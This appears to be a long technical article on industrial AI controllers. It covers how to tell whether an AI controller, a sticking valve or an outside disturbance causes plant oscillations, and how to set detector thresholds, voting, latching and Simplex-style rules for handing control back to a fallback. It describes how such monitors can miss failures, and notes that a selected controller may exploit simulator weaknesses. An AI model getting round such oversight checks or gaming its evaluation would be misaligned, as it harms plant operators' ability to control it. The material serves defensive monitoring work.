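A controller with several outputs can also oscillate in ways that no single process variable shows. Suppose two valves supply coolant to one reactor, and the AI repeatedly opens one by 10 points while closing the other by 10, then reverses both moves. The total flow and the temperature stay constant while both valves wear. A test on each command would find this oscillation, and a test on the difference between the two commands could find it even if the swings were half as large. With dozens of outputs,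 principal component analysis can select the combinations that vary most, and the detector can test each one for regular swings. Several alarms with the same period should count as one oscillation, since a swing in one loop easily spreads to its neighbours.

The detector should also include periods when a signal is at its limit, which Hägglund's later paper advises ignoring because the loop is not operating normally. When only the valve's limits stop an oscillation from growing, these periods are the clearest evidence that the AI's gain is too high.

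The advice to leave out periods of manual control still holds, and it is a reason to run the detector inside the DCS. Hägglund notes that external computers often lack the controller's mode and internal signals, and receive measurements that have been filtered and sampled differently. An AI on a separate computer may have the same gaps in its data. If the DCS also records which controller was active, engineers can run the same test on periods under conventional control to learn how much the process swings without the AI.

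## Finding out whether the AI controller caused the oscillation

Suppose a plant puts an AI controller in charge of ten loops on Monday, and by Wednesday a detector has found oscillations in three of them. The AI could have caused them, but the plant might have found about as many without it. *A Simple Test to Confirm Control Valve Stiction* (Choudhury, Kariwala and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1992 estimate that valve problems alone make about 30% of loops oscillate. Recordings from the weeks before Monday would show whether the three oscillations are new.

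### Other possible causes

A sticking valve is the most likely alternative cause. *Loop and Performance Assessment*, a textbook chapter, describes valve friction as the most common cause of oscillation and bad tuning as less likely, because engineers usually tune PID controllers cautiously. The oscillation can also come from outside the loop, for example from a steam supply with fluctuating pressure or from a neighbouring loop. Thornhill and Horch (2006), in *Advances and New Directions in Plant-Wide Controller Performance Assessment*, point out that modern plants recycle material and heat and have little spare tank volume, so a disturbance in one loop easily spreads to others.

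Sometimes the AI and the valve cause the oscillation together. If an operator adjusts a sticking valve by hand every 15 minutes, the valve rests near the right position and nothing cycles. An AI that keeps correcting the small remaining error can start the stick-and-jump cycle on its first day. According to Thornhill and Horch, a sticking valve on a process that settles by itself causes a steady cycle under a PI controller but not under a purely proportional one. The oscillation would therefore stop if an operator took over such a loop but would probably continue under a PI controller, and the valve needs repair in either case.

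### Switching the controller to manual

The classical test is to switch the controller to manual, which holds the valve command constant, and see whether the oscillation stops. In Hägglund's 1992 procedure, an oscillation that continues must come from outside the loop. If it stops, the cause is the valve or the controller's tuning, and the operator then changes the valve command in small steps to find out which. The process responds to every step if the valve is healthy, but a sticking valve stays still for several steps and then jumps.

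The operator has to wait for the old swing to fade. The heating process from the earlier sections oscillates every 3.6 minutes at its gain limit of 8. In that process, the effect of past valve movements falls to about 1% in eight minutes, so a swing that lasts longer has another source.

Switching to manual may also shrink the oscillation without stopping it, because feedback can amplify a disturbance that it did not create. The heating loop doubles an external swing with a period of 3.6 minutes at a gain of 4 and quadruples it at a gain of 6. Switching to manual would cut the swing to half its size in the first case and a quarter in the second. The operator should therefore compare amplitudes before and after the switch, because the controller can account for much of the swing even when the source is outside the loop.

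Three situations can make the test misleading:

- An external oscillation may end by chance during the test. If it comes in hour-long spells, an eight-minute test has a 13% chance of coinciding with the end of one. Switching the controller back on and seeing whether the oscillation returns makes this error much less likely.
- Friction can occur in the pilot valve of the positioner, the device that moves the main valve to its commanded position. *Loop and Performance Assessment* warns that the loop may then keep oscillating in manual, which wrongly suggests an outside source.
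- Two loops can oscillate through their effect on each other even though each is well tuned on its own. Opening either loop breaks the cycle, so the test points to whichever one the operator happened to open. *Oscillation Diagnosis in Control Loops* (2006) describes the diagnosis of such coupling as still partly unsolved.

The valve's position when the operator switches to manual also matters. Suppose a tank's outlet valve swings between 35% and 45% open, and an average opening of 40% keeps the level steady. If the operator switches to manual when the valve is at 35%, the level rises by about 1 point a minute and can reach the 90% trip in 40 minutes. Setting the valve to its average over the last full cycle avoids most of this drift. However, Choudhury and colleagues note that plants often cannot put a loop in manual because of safety, lost production or the effect on other loops.

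### Separating the AI, the PID loop and the valve

When an AI sends setpoints to a PID loop, putting the PID controller in manual disconnects both at once. The oscillation would stop whether the AI, the PID tuning or the valve was at fault. Engineers can separate them by starting at the top:

| Action | Result | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the AI's setpoint constant and leave the PID loop in automatic | Oscillation stops | The loop that runs through the AI |
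| | Oscillation continues | The PID loop, the valve or an outside source |
| Put the PID loop in manual | Oscillation stops | PID tuning or the valve |
| | Oscillation continues | An outside source |
| Move the valve command in small steps | Process follows each step | PID tuning |
| | Process ignores small steps, then jumps | The valve |

If the oscillation stops when engineers hold the setpoint constant, the AI was part of the loop sustaining it. The AI's software may not have changed, though, because a slower PID loop beneath it can have the same effect as a software change. If the AI controls several setpoints, it can sustain the oscillation through the others, so engineers may have to hold all of them constant. When each cycle lasts an hour, this step alone takes an hour or two.

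Holding the setpoint is a partial handover, because the PID loop then controls the process without the AI. The test therefore carries some of the same risks as a handover, such as leaving the process at a setpoint that suited conditions an hour ago. Like a handover, it also stops the oscillation if the AI was sustaining it.

### Changing the gain instead

Choudhury and colleagues propose changing the controller gain while the loop stays closed and checking whether the oscillation's frequency changes. They simulated a pulp-concentration loop and a level loop with sticking valves and doubled the controller gain twice. The oscillation became faster each time. Its amplitude grew in the first loop and shrank in the second, so amplitude was not a reliable sign. They then fed the concentration loop's oscillation into a level loop with a healthy valve. Doubling the level controller's gain left the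 frequency unchanged, because the oscillation came from outside that loop.

The test was used at a Mitsubishi Chemical plant in Mizushima, Japan, where the condenser level of a distillation column was swinging widely. Another 26 variables oscillated with a similar period. Analysis of normal operating data suggested that the cause was a valve in a pressure loop. That loop was too critical to put in manual, so staff raised its gain by 50%. The level then oscillated faster, with smaller swings. The plant kept the higher gain and scheduled the valve for maintenance at the next shutdown. The paper was written before the valve was repaired, so it doesn't show whether the repair ended the oscillation.

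Raising the gain is a poor way to test whether an AI controller that may already be too aggressive is causing the oscillation. In the heating loop, when only the valve's limits stop the oscillation from growing, its period is 3.6 minutes at gains of both 10 and 15. The unchanged period would wrongly suggest an outside source, and the test would make the swing slightly bigger.

Lowering the gain is more informative. A neural network has no gain setting, but software can halve each command's distance from its recent average. In the heating loop, this would lower the gain from 10 to 5, below the limit of 8, and the oscillation would die out. A cycle caused by a sticking valve would usually continue but slow down. For the paper-mill loop described earlier, Hägglund's formula predicts that the period would grow from 10 to 24 seconds. An oscillation that starts outside the loop would keep the same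 period.

Level loops are an exception. In processes that accumulate material or energy, too little gain combined with fast integral action can cause a slow oscillation (McMillan, 2024, *Ask the Automation Pros*), and halving the gain would make it worse.

### Timing and period

The log of the AI's actions is the easiest evidence to get. If the AI acts every ten minutes, though, the log will always show an action in the ten minutes before an oscillation starts, so that timing alone doesn't suggest the AI caused it. Rare events, such as a new model version or a changed limit, are more informative. If the plant updates the model once a week, an unrelated oscillation has only a 0.6% chance of starting in the hour after an update. Investigators should compare the time of these events with the time of the first unusual swing, since the alarm may come hours later.

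Updates to an AI controller often coincide with other changes. At ENEOS Materials, a new version of the controller started right after a maintenance shutdown. If an oscillation had begun that week, it could have come from the new model or from any valve, sensor or PID setting that someone had changed during the shutdown.

The period of the oscillation hints at the mechanism. McMillan's rules of thumb compare it with the dead time, the delay before a valve movement has any visible effect. If the oscillation is dying out, a period shorter than 4 dead times suggests too much gain, and one longer than 6 dead times suggests too much integral action. The rules come from experience with PID loops, and McMillan gives no error rates.

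In a loop controlled by an AI, the dead time must include the delay from the AI's computer and data link. An oscillation period of 6.3 minutes is more than 6 times a process dead time of 1 minute, which suggests that integral action is the cause. But if the AI adds 40 seconds of delay, the same period is less than 4 times the total dead time, which suggests that gain is the cause.

For an AI that adjusts setpoints, the period of the oscillation is more useful for ruling the AI out than for confirming it as the cause. A swing that repeats every 3.6 minutes is too fast to come from an AI that acts every ten minutes. An hour-long swing could come from the AI, but it could also come from a sticking valve with a slow PID controller.

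### The shape of the wave

When a valve sticks in a flow loop under a PI controller, the measurement often resembles a square wave and the controller output a triangular wave. Too much gain usually produces something close to a sine wave, and so do most external disturbances.

If a valve reports its actual position, engineers can plot that position against the command. The plot is a straight line for a healthy valve and a loop with flat sections and jumps for a sticking one. Choudhury and colleagues estimated in 2005 that more than 95% of industrial valves did not report their position. That share has probably fallen since, and adding position sensors to the few valves that an AI moves directly should be affordable.

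Without the position, software has to infer friction from the controller output and the measurement. O'Neill, Khalid and colleagues (2023), in *A one-class support vector machine for detecting valve stiction*, compared their own classifier with 17 earlier methods on up to 81 industrial loops. These are some of the results:

| Method | Sticking valves found | Other loops wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
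| Fitted valve-and-process model (HAMM3) | 33 of 36 | 34 of 45 |
| Curve fitting | 22 of 29 | 16 of 21 |
| Bicoherence and ellipse fitting | 23 of 24 | 8 of 33 |
| Neural network (SDN) | 26 of 36 | 9 of 44 |
| O'Neill's classifier | 24 of 36 | 3 of 45 |
| O'Neill's classifier with resampling | 27 of 36 | 3 of 45 |

Suppose an engineer initially puts the probability of a sticking valve at 50%. A positive result from the fitted model raises it only to 55%, because that method also flags most healthy valves. From the same 50%, a positive result from the last classifier raises the probability to 92%, and a negative result lowers it to 21%.

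Those last figures are probably optimistic, because O'Neill and colleagues added the resampling step, which adjusts the number of swings in each data window, after studying the classifier's mistakes on the same loops. On ten further loops from the company Phillips 66, all with sticking valves, the classifier detected four without resampling and six with it. Bansal reports 95% accuracy for a simpler test on 20 industrial loops. But the test's AUROC was only 0.684 on the 58 loops used to set its threshold, so the 20 loops may have been easier.

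An AI controller can also produce this pattern. The hotel controller described earlier has to hold its valve command for three cycles after a move, which causes the same rests and jumps as friction. If the command jumps, the steps come from the AI or its rules, but if the command changes smoothly while the flow jumps, the valve is sticking.

### Tracing the oscillation through the plant

When many signals oscillate with the same period, engineers can look for the one closest to the source. A sticking valve or faulty sensor produces a jagged wave, and tanks, pipes and heat exchangers smooth the wave as it spreads. Thornhill and Horch therefore look for the most nonlinear signal. One test compares each signal with artificial copies that have the same frequencies but randomly shifted phases. If the original differs clearly from its copies, something nonlinear produced it.

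In a refinery unit, this method traced a plant-wide oscillation with a period of about 7 minutes to a steam-flow loop. Condensate was collecting behind the steam meter's orifice plate and periodically siphoning through, so the controller was reacting to faulty sensor readings. Two nearby pressure loops oscillated with a period of 6.3 minutes and showed no nonlinearity. Thornhill and Horch suspected that their controllers were disturbing each other. An engineer who treated both oscillations as one would have missed this second problem.

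The method works less well for determining whether the AI controller or a valve in the same loop caused the oscillation. A neural network with steep responses or output limits is also nonlinear, so the most nonlinear signal could be next to either one.

Engineers can also look for the signal that moves first. In a steady oscillation the order is ambiguous, because a flow that leads a temperature by 3 minutes in a 12-minute cycle also trails it by 9. Clock errors between instruments make the order even harder to determine. Bansal's method calculates the delay at which each pair of signals matches best and ranks the variables by how consistently they lead the others. It identified the source of 88.65% of oscillatory faults in simulated processes. The first few swings are better evidence than later ones, because the oscillation has not yet spread through the plant.

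Transfer entropy measures how much adding one signal's past improves a prediction of a second signal made from the second signal's own past. Thornhill and Horch describe a joint study by BP and University College London that applied it to a process with a recycle stream. The resulting map contained every variable in the recycle in order of flow, which suggested that the recycle itself, rather than any one controller, caused the oscillation. An AI that reads dozens of sensors and moves several valves also connects many variables, so it may appear in the map whether or not it started the oscillation.

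Power engineers can trace an oscillation more directly by calculating the flow of energy. *Locating the Sources of Sub-synchronous Oscillations* (Zheng, Huang et al., 2023) uses this calculation in a simulated grid to narrow down which converters feed an oscillation, then tests those converters for nonlinearity. A chemical plant has no single equivalent quantity across flows, temperatures and compositions.

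### Replaying the AI controller

Engineers can feed the recorded measurements to a copy of the AI controller and compare its commands with the logged ones. If they match, the engineers know they have the right software version and inputs. A match doesn't show that the AI caused the oscillation, because the controller would have issued the same commands if a sticking valve had caused the same swing in the measurements.

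Replay is more useful when engineers measure how strongly the AI responds. At a period of 3.6 minutes, the heating process turns a valve swing of 8 points into a temperature swing of 1°C, delayed by half a cycle. If the copy responds to a 1°C temperature swing with a 9-point valve swing and no added delay, each trip round the loop makes the swing 9/8 as large, so the AI can sustain the oscillation by itself. If the copy responds with only 3 points, each trip reduces the swing to 3/8 of its size, and the oscillation would die out without another source. The AI would still amplify a swing from an outside source to 1.6 times its size.

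This calculation needs a good model of the process at the oscillation's period, which may be hard to get if the plant has changed. Engineers should repeat it for several swing sizes, since a network can respond proportionally more to small errors than to large ones. The copy of the controller also needs the same internal memory as the original and the same inputs, uncompressed. The method follows from standard loop analysis, but how well it works on learned controllers in real plants remains to be shown.

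### When the controller learns from the oscillation

A wrong diagnosis can do lasting damage if an adaptive controller makes it, because such a controller retunes itself from the plant's behaviour. Hägglund found that external oscillations near the ultimate frequency were among the most common reasons for bad performance in adaptive controllers. The controller responds to these oscillations by lowering its gain, as it would if too high a gain had caused them.

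In the heating loop, this can look like an improvement. At a gain of 4, the loop doubles an external swing whose period matches the loop's ultimate period. Lowering the gain to 2 cuts the amplification to a factor of 1.33, and a gain of 1 cuts it to 1.14. The swing shrinks each time, but the share of a steady disturbance that the controller leaves uncorrected rises from 20% to 33% and then 50%.

Hägglund's remedy was to detect the oscillation and stop the adaptation. In *Supervision of adaptive control algorithms*, Hägglund and Åström (2000) extended this to other periods when measurements can be misleading, such as the start of a disturbance or times when a signal is at its limit. Their principle is that a controller should adapt only when its own output caused the change in the measurement. *Loop and Performance Assessment* suggests that the lack of such safeguards may be the main reason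 few plants use continuously adapting controllers.

An AI controller that keeps learning in service has the same difficulty identifying the cause of an oscillation, so pausing its updates during one seems sensible. Pausing leaves the latest version running, however, so if the latest update caused the oscillation, the plant needs to restore an older version. The effect of a wrong update is harder to predict than with an adaptive PID controller, which usually becomes too cautious. A learned controller can also become more aggressive, as in the earlier example where a cold spell made a valve look weaker than it was.

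Many AI controllers don't learn while they run. The risk comes when they are next retrained, because the records may include weeks of oscillation caused by a sticking valve. Engineers should label those periods with their cause, or leave them out if the cause is unknown.

### Diagnosing first or disengaging first

The reason to diagnose an oscillation before switching off the AI controller is that the AI is often not at fault. If a valve is sticking, handing the loop to a PI controller gives up the AI's benefits and probably leaves the oscillation in place. Staff may also lose confidence in a controller that was working properly. Thornhill and Hägglund (1997) note in *Detection and Diagnosis of Oscillation in Control Loops* that a full diagnosis usually requires taking the loop out of routine operation, but that patterns in ordinary data can show which special test to run. An hour spent examining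 wave shapes and logs might be enough to identify the faulty valve.

The main reason to disengage the AI before diagnosing the oscillation is that diagnosis can take too long. O'Neill's classifier works best with about 1,000 samples, which take 83 minutes to collect at one every five seconds. At a gain of 11, the heating loop's swings grow more than sevenfold in 20 minutes. Disengaging early also loses little evidence if the plant first saves the AI's inputs, commands and internal state, because holding the AI's output is one of the most informative tests available.

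*Decentralized Approach to Detect and Eliminate Flapping Phenomena due to Flexible Resources* (Vaca and Milano, 2025) takes this approach in simulated power grids, where many devices can switch on and off against each other. Each device that detects a sustained oscillation becomes less likely to switch, without finding out which device started it. When two voltage regulators are in series, one stops adjusting first, and the other stops only if the oscillation continues. A plant could similarly halve the AI's moves before removing the AI completely, though a reactor tolerates less trial and error than a group of small electrical loads.

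If the swings are steady and well inside their limits, staff have time to diagnose the cause before deciding whether to disengage the AI. At Mizushima, for example, the plant kept running with a suspect valve until the next shutdown. If the swings are growing, or an ordinary disturbance could push them far enough to trip the plant, staff should disengage the AI first, even though the cause may turn out to be a valve.

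## Turning detector signals into a decision to stop the AI controller

When oscillations are growing, staff have no time to debate whether to trust the AI controller, so a plant needs rules written in advance for when to stop it. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to "identify and deploy thresholds for defaulting back to non-AI systems", for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. They also warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

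The agencies also warn that AI systems can raise false alarms, which may cause needless downtime or safety incidents and can distract operators into making further errors. False alarms from a detector that monitors an AI controller can do the same harm. All of this guidance is voluntary.

A plant can sort its triggers into three groups and stop the AI when any one of them occurs:

| Group | Examples |
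|---|---|
| AI health | Missing or corrupt inputs, out-of-distribution data, oscillations that follow the AI's own moves |
| Safety | A pressure, temperature or level close to its trip limit, a confirmed leak, loss of cooling water or power |
| Human judgement | Operators see something in the plant that conflicts with the AI's output, or security staff suspect tampering |

Neither the guidance nor a list like this specifies how abnormal a score has to be, how long it has to stay abnormal, how many false alarms are acceptable or what to do when detectors disagree. The third group, however, needs no threshold. At ENEOS Materials, operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. A written rule would have let them stop it without asking, although stopping it turned out to be unnecessary.

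Newer documents don't fill the gap, so for now plants have to choose their own thresholds. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note from the US standards institute NIST, call for AI that degrades gracefully and for monitoring of conditions "outside verified regions of validity", but they set no thresholds. In September, NIST released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), but none of the main changes it announced concerns AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The standards bodies are drafting a fuller specification, and the comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples, closed in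 April 2026.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal readings raises about 14 false alarms a day at one reading a minute (1,440 × 0.01). The simplest remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. If readings were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row at any given minute would be 0.01³, or one in a million, which works out to about once in 23 months.

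Plant readings are not independent. Suppose that after one false alarm the next reading has an 80% chance of raising another, perhaps because a cold night has shifted several temperatures at once. The detector still flags 14 readings a day, but they come in about three runs averaging five minutes. Since 64% of these runs last at least three minutes, a rule of three alarms in a row would needlessly stop the AI controller 1.8 times a day. To reduce that to once a month, the rule would have to require 21 alarms in a row.

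Engineers can replay a proposed rule over several months of normal recordings and count how often it would have stopped the AI, which shows how badly their own data cluster. The recordings need to include changeovers, start-ups and bad weather, when false alarms are most likely.

CISA also advises comparing false positives with the base rate of true positives. If the AI controller fails twice a year and the rule catches both failures but raises 1.8 false alarms a day, only about one alarm in 340 would be real, and operators would soon learn to override the alarms. With one false alarm a month, one in seven would be real. That is still low, but it might be tolerable if each false alarm leads to only a few hours of less efficient operation.

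### Fitting the decision into the time available

Waiting for confirmation uses up part of the process safety time, which is the time from the start of a failure to a hazardous event if nothing intervenes. In the earlier tank example, the level rises from 50% by 2 percentage points a minute, so the tank would overflow after 25 minutes. The goal is to stop the AI before the safety system trips at 90%, after 20 minutes.

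The fallback controller needs some of the 20 minutes to stop the level rising. In the simple tank model, a rise of 2 points a minute means the valve is 30% open when it should be 40% open. If the handover takes a minute and the fallback controller then opens the valve by 2 points a minute, the level rises by 2 points during the handover and another 5 while the valve opens. The handover therefore has to begin before the level reaches 83%, which leaves 16.5 minutes to detect and confirm the fault.

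The next table compares several rules for the scaled residual z, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation. The CUSUM is the running sum from the earlier section, with an allowance of 0.5. The figures assume one normally distributed, independent reading a minute:

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
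| One reading above the 99% limit | 100 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Three such readings in a row | 23 months | 23 hours |
| CUSUM above 5 | 16 hours | 10 minutes |
| CUSUM above 8 | 13 days | 16 minutes |
| CUSUM above 12 | 24 months | 24 minutes |

Requiring three alarms in a row raises false alarms about as often as a CUSUM threshold of 12, but it takes 23 hours to detect this small fault, while the CUSUM takes 24 minutes. Counting alarms discards most of the information in each reading, because a reading just below the limit resets the count to zero, while the CUSUM still adds it to the total. The difference nearly disappears for large faults, with both rules responding to a shift of four standard deviations in about three or four minutes.

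No row in the table suits the tank for the small shift. A threshold of 12 detects the shift too late, a threshold of 8 takes almost all of the 16.5 minutes on average and would often take longer, and a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm every 16 hours. A more accurate plant model would help more than another threshold. If it halved the normal spread of the residuals, the same fault would become a shift of two standard deviations, and the CUSUM would pass 12 after about 9 minutes. Clustered residuals would shorten the times between false alarms here as well, so engineers also need to test these thresholds by replaying real data.

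### Combining several detectors

Safety engineers often use voting, in which the plant acts when two out of three instruments agree. For three detectors that each flag 1% of normal readings and miss 20% of faulty ones, with independent errors, the choice of rule matters a great deal:

| Rule | Normal readings flagged | Faulty readings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 10.4% |
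| All three | 0.0001% | 48.8% |

Stopping the AI controller when two of three detectors raise an alarm is a good compromise if their errors are independent. Detectors that read the same historian don't have independent errors, since one frozen data link can cause errors in all three.

Voting also makes sense only among detectors for the same type of failure. A plant might have a distance score for unfamiliar data, a residual test for a changed response and an area test for oscillations. If the AI makes a familiar process oscillate, the distance score and the residual test can both stay normal, and a two-out-of-three vote would reject the area test's correct alarm. Each type of failure should have its own vote, and any one vote that passes should be enough to trigger action. No vote should block action when an operator calls for it or when the process approaches a trip limit.

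If any type of signal can stop the AI, the false alarms add up. Ten triggers that each give one false alarm a year would stop it about every five weeks. The plant therefore has to limit the total rate of false alarms and divide that allowance among the triggers, with a larger share for failures that develop fast or do serious damage.

### Warnings, partial restrictions and latching

A plant can use separate thresholds for a warning and for disengagement. For a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM in the table would reach a warning threshold of 8 on average eight minutes before it reached a disengagement threshold of 12. An operator could use those minutes to look at a second level gauge or check whether someone has just changed the product grade. The lower threshold would cause a false warning about every 13 days, but a false warning is much less disruptive than a false disengagement.

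Between a warning and disengagement there are partial responses, each with its own danger:

| Response | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the AI's output | A brief gap in the data | The process drifts and nothing corrects it |
| Limit how fast the output can move | Unusual data in a steady process | The limit adds lag, which can start or worsen an oscillation |
| Let the AI advise only | Doubtful decisions based on sound data | Operators copy bad advice into the fallback's setpoints |
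| Disengage the AI | Growing swings, suspected tampering or an approaching trip | The fallback may control the process less well |

In both of the last two responses, the fallback controller runs the process, but only one lets operators still see the AI's recommendations. Seeing them helps with diagnosis when the AI is wrong and the data are right, but it is best to hide them when the data are wrong.

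A freeze needs a time limit, because a valve held in the wrong position can slowly cause the tank to trip, as happened in the earlier test in manual mode. The software could freeze the output for up to five minutes and then disengage the AI if the data have not returned. Safety triggers should skip the partial steps, because each step uses time that the fallback may need.

After a disengagement, the decision should usually latch, meaning that the AI stays off until a person resets it. Without a latch, the plant can cycle between controllers. For example, the AI might drive the level from 50% to 60% in five minutes, after which the detector hands over to a PID controller that restores the level in fifteen. All the scores are then normal, so the software returns control to the AI, which drives the level up again. This cycle would repeat 72 times a day, making the switching itself a slow oscillation.

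A common alternative to latching is hysteresis, which returns control to the AI only after the score falls well below the alarm threshold. Hysteresis prevents rapid switching when a noisy score hovers near the threshold. It does not break the 20-minute cycle, because the PID controller brings the score back to normal each time. The drawback of latching is that staff have to deal with every false alarm. If each reset takes a two-hour review, the AI would be off for nearly four hours a day at 1.8 false alarms a day, but only two hours a month at one false alarm a month. Warnings don't need a latch, though the software should log them.

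### Switching while the fallback can still recover the plant

In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a decision module chooses between an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify and a simple one that engineers understand well. The module lets the advanced controller act as long as the simple one could still take over and keep the plant within its limits, whether or not the data are unusual.

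In the tank, this depends on both the level and the valve position. Each point that the valve is below 40% open raises the level by 0.2 points a minute. If the level is rising by r points a minute, the one-minute handover adds r points, and reopening the valve at 2 points a minute adds a further 1.25r². The latest level at which the fallback can take over without a trip is therefore

90 − r − 1.25r²

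| Valve opening | Rise per minute | Latest level for starting the handover |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 point | 88% |
| 30% | 2 points | 83% |
| 20% | 4 points | 66% |
| 10% | 6 points | 39% |

In the last row, the AI closes the valve to 10% while the level is 50%, and the tank will trip even if the fallback takes over at once. At that level, the fallback can recover only if the valve is at least about 14% open. The decision module therefore has to check each command before the valve moves and allow for the worst command the AI could send before the next check.

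For processes with many variables, engineers can describe the recoverable region with a single function. If x holds the deviations from the target state, they look for a matrix P such that

V(x) = xᵀPx

decreases whenever the fallback controls the plant. They then find the largest value c for which every state with V(x) ≤ c respects all the limits. A plant that starts inside this region stays inside it under the fallback controller, so the module keeps the AI in control only if the predicted next state still has V(x) ≤ c. The region is usually smaller than the true recoverable one, so this version errs towards switching early.

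A novelty threshold and a Simplex rule can disagree in both directions. An unfamiliar feedstock with the level at 50% and the valve at 40% would set off a novelty alarm, but the fallback could take over at any time, so the switch would not be urgent. A level of 70% with the valve 20% open may have occurred often in training, perhaps because the training simulator let valves move faster. The novelty score would then be low, even though the fallback could no longer prevent a trip.

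The Simplex rule is better for preventing trips, because it measures how much room the fallback has left and doesn't interrupt an AI that is handling new conditions well. But it relies on a correct model of the plant and correct measurements, and either may fail. If scale buildup halves the effect of the outlet valve, the valve has to move twice as far to stop the same rise. The limit for a rise of 2 points a minute then falls from 83% to 78%, and a module that still uses 83% will switch too late. A sensor that reads 10 points low is worse, because the true level would be 93% by the time the screen showed 83%.

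The detectors from the earlier sections can therefore support the Simplex rule without replacing it. When the residual test suggests that the valve has lost some of its effect, the module could switch to the lower limit. When the sensor checks fail, it could disengage the AI while the tank level is still well below the limit. Plants also need a separate oscillation trigger, because a tank whose level swings steadily may stay recoverable indefinitely and never trigger the Simplex rule. The limit also needs a margin for ordinary surges in the feed, because the fallback can't absorb one if the module waits until the last recoverable moment to switch.

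### A threshold set by the share of missed failures

Where engineers can't calculate a recoverable region, they can set the threshold from examples of the AI performing badly. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) tests this on a simulated power network, where a learned controller sets generators, batteries and other equipment each hour. The fallback is a conventional optimiser that calculates the cheapest settings within the network's limits for the current hour.

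The detector measures how much several neural networks disagree about the consequences of the controller's action. Each one predicts a probability distribution P of the total future reward, which combines operating costs with penalties for overloads and bad voltages. The score is

U = (1/B) Σ W(P_b, P̄)²

where B is the number of predictions, P̄ is their average and W measures the distance between two distributions. If each prediction were a single number, U would simply be their variance. Predictions of −13, −14 and −15 would give 0.7, while −8, −14 and −20 would give 24. The ensemble disagreement described earlier concerns the next state, so it can react to differences that don't affect the outcome. This score concerns the outcome itself.

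Zhang compared it with several measures of novelty. The first column of results shows how well each score separated unfamiliar episodes from normal ones. The others show how well it ranked unfamiliar episodes by the harm that followed, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation:

| Score | AUROC | Ranking by lost reward | Ranking by added constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about reward | 0.97–0.99 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
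| Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.98 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Estimated data density | 0.98 | −0.17 | 0.11 |

All of the scores were about equally good at recognising unfamiliar conditions, but the novelty scores barely indicated which of those conditions were harmful. Their correlations with harm also varied a lot between trained controllers. This is good evidence against using a high novelty score as a measure of danger, though it comes from one simulated network. Disagreement about reward, like disagreement about the next state, can miss a changed valve response while the readings still look ordinary.

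To set the threshold, Zhang collects states from a separate set of simulations in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference policy, and calculates U for each of them. The threshold is set so that a chosen share of these critical states scores below it and is missed. If that share is 10%, the other 90% score at or above the threshold and trigger the fallback. This is more useful than a limit such as "the 99th percentile of normal data" because it relates directly to failures. But it requires examples of failure, and for a plant, most of those would have to come from a simulator.

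| Accepted share of missed critical states | Episodes that used the fallback | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

Handing over episodes at random should remove a share of the excess cost about equal to the share of episodes handed over. Using the score to choose episodes removed about 18 percentage points more than that in the first row and 26 more in the second. That is a real benefit, but the learned controller kept full control in only a quarter to two-fifths of the test episodes. The rule doesn't limit handovers in normal operation, because it is calibrated only on states in which the controller did badly, so a plant would also have to measure how often the score exceeds the threshold on ordinary days.

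The share of missed failures is also uncertain when there are few examples. With 50 critical states, the 10% threshold is roughly the fifth-lowest score, and the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 20%. Each new version of the AI needs its own calibration, since Zhang found that the scores of separately trained models are not comparable.

The rule has no latch, so the active controller can change at every step. This is less of a problem in a simulated network with hourly decisions than in a distillation column, which may need hours to settle after a change of controller. The network tests also included falsified sensor readings, which raised the score as intended. On a real plant, a fallback controller using the same false readings could also make bad decisions, so suspected tampering should trigger a switch to a fallback with independent measurements.

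### Approving a controller before it runs

Some AI controllers should never be switched on. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that classifies a trained controller as deploy, reject or abstain. If the result is abstain, the plant uses PID control or model predictive control (MPC) instead. The team tried the method on a simulated papermaking process and the Tennessee Eastman simulator.

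Each controller first runs in simulations with sensor noise, delays, drift and process faults. Each run scores 1 minus a weighted sum of three penalties: how often the process left its limits, how bad the worst cases were, and how long recovery took. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. The search concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, especially those expected in the plant. It needed 152 simulated runs, compared with 185 to 320 for other methods.

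A neural network then estimates from these results the risk p that the controller is unsafe, meaning that it would fail in more than 5% of the specified conditions. Because this estimate can be too low, the method adds a margin q, which comes from the errors the network made on 500 other controllers:

- If p + q ≤ 0.05, deploy the controller.
- If p > 0.05, reject it.
- Otherwise, abstain.

With a margin of 0.02, for example, the method would approve a controller with an estimated risk of 2%, abstain at 4% and reject at 6%. The margin is the same for every controller, so a poor risk estimator can prevent all approvals. If the network estimated a risk below 95% for 50 or more unsafe controllers among the 500, q would exceed 0.05 and the method would approve nothing.

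The method gave a definite answer for 88.6% of controllers, and 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe, compared with 79.8% and 8.6% for the next-best method. Much of this result comes from the option to abstain, since unsafe approvals rose to 16.4% when Jang and colleagues removed it.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the measured result. Under the guarantee, at most 10% of all controllers should be both approved and unsafe, so if the method approved half of them, up to a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe. The guarantee also assumes that the new controller resembles a random draw from the same group as the 500 calibration controllers. If engineers train thirty controllers and submit the one with the best simulated results, they break this assumption, because that controller may have exploited a weakness in the simulator.

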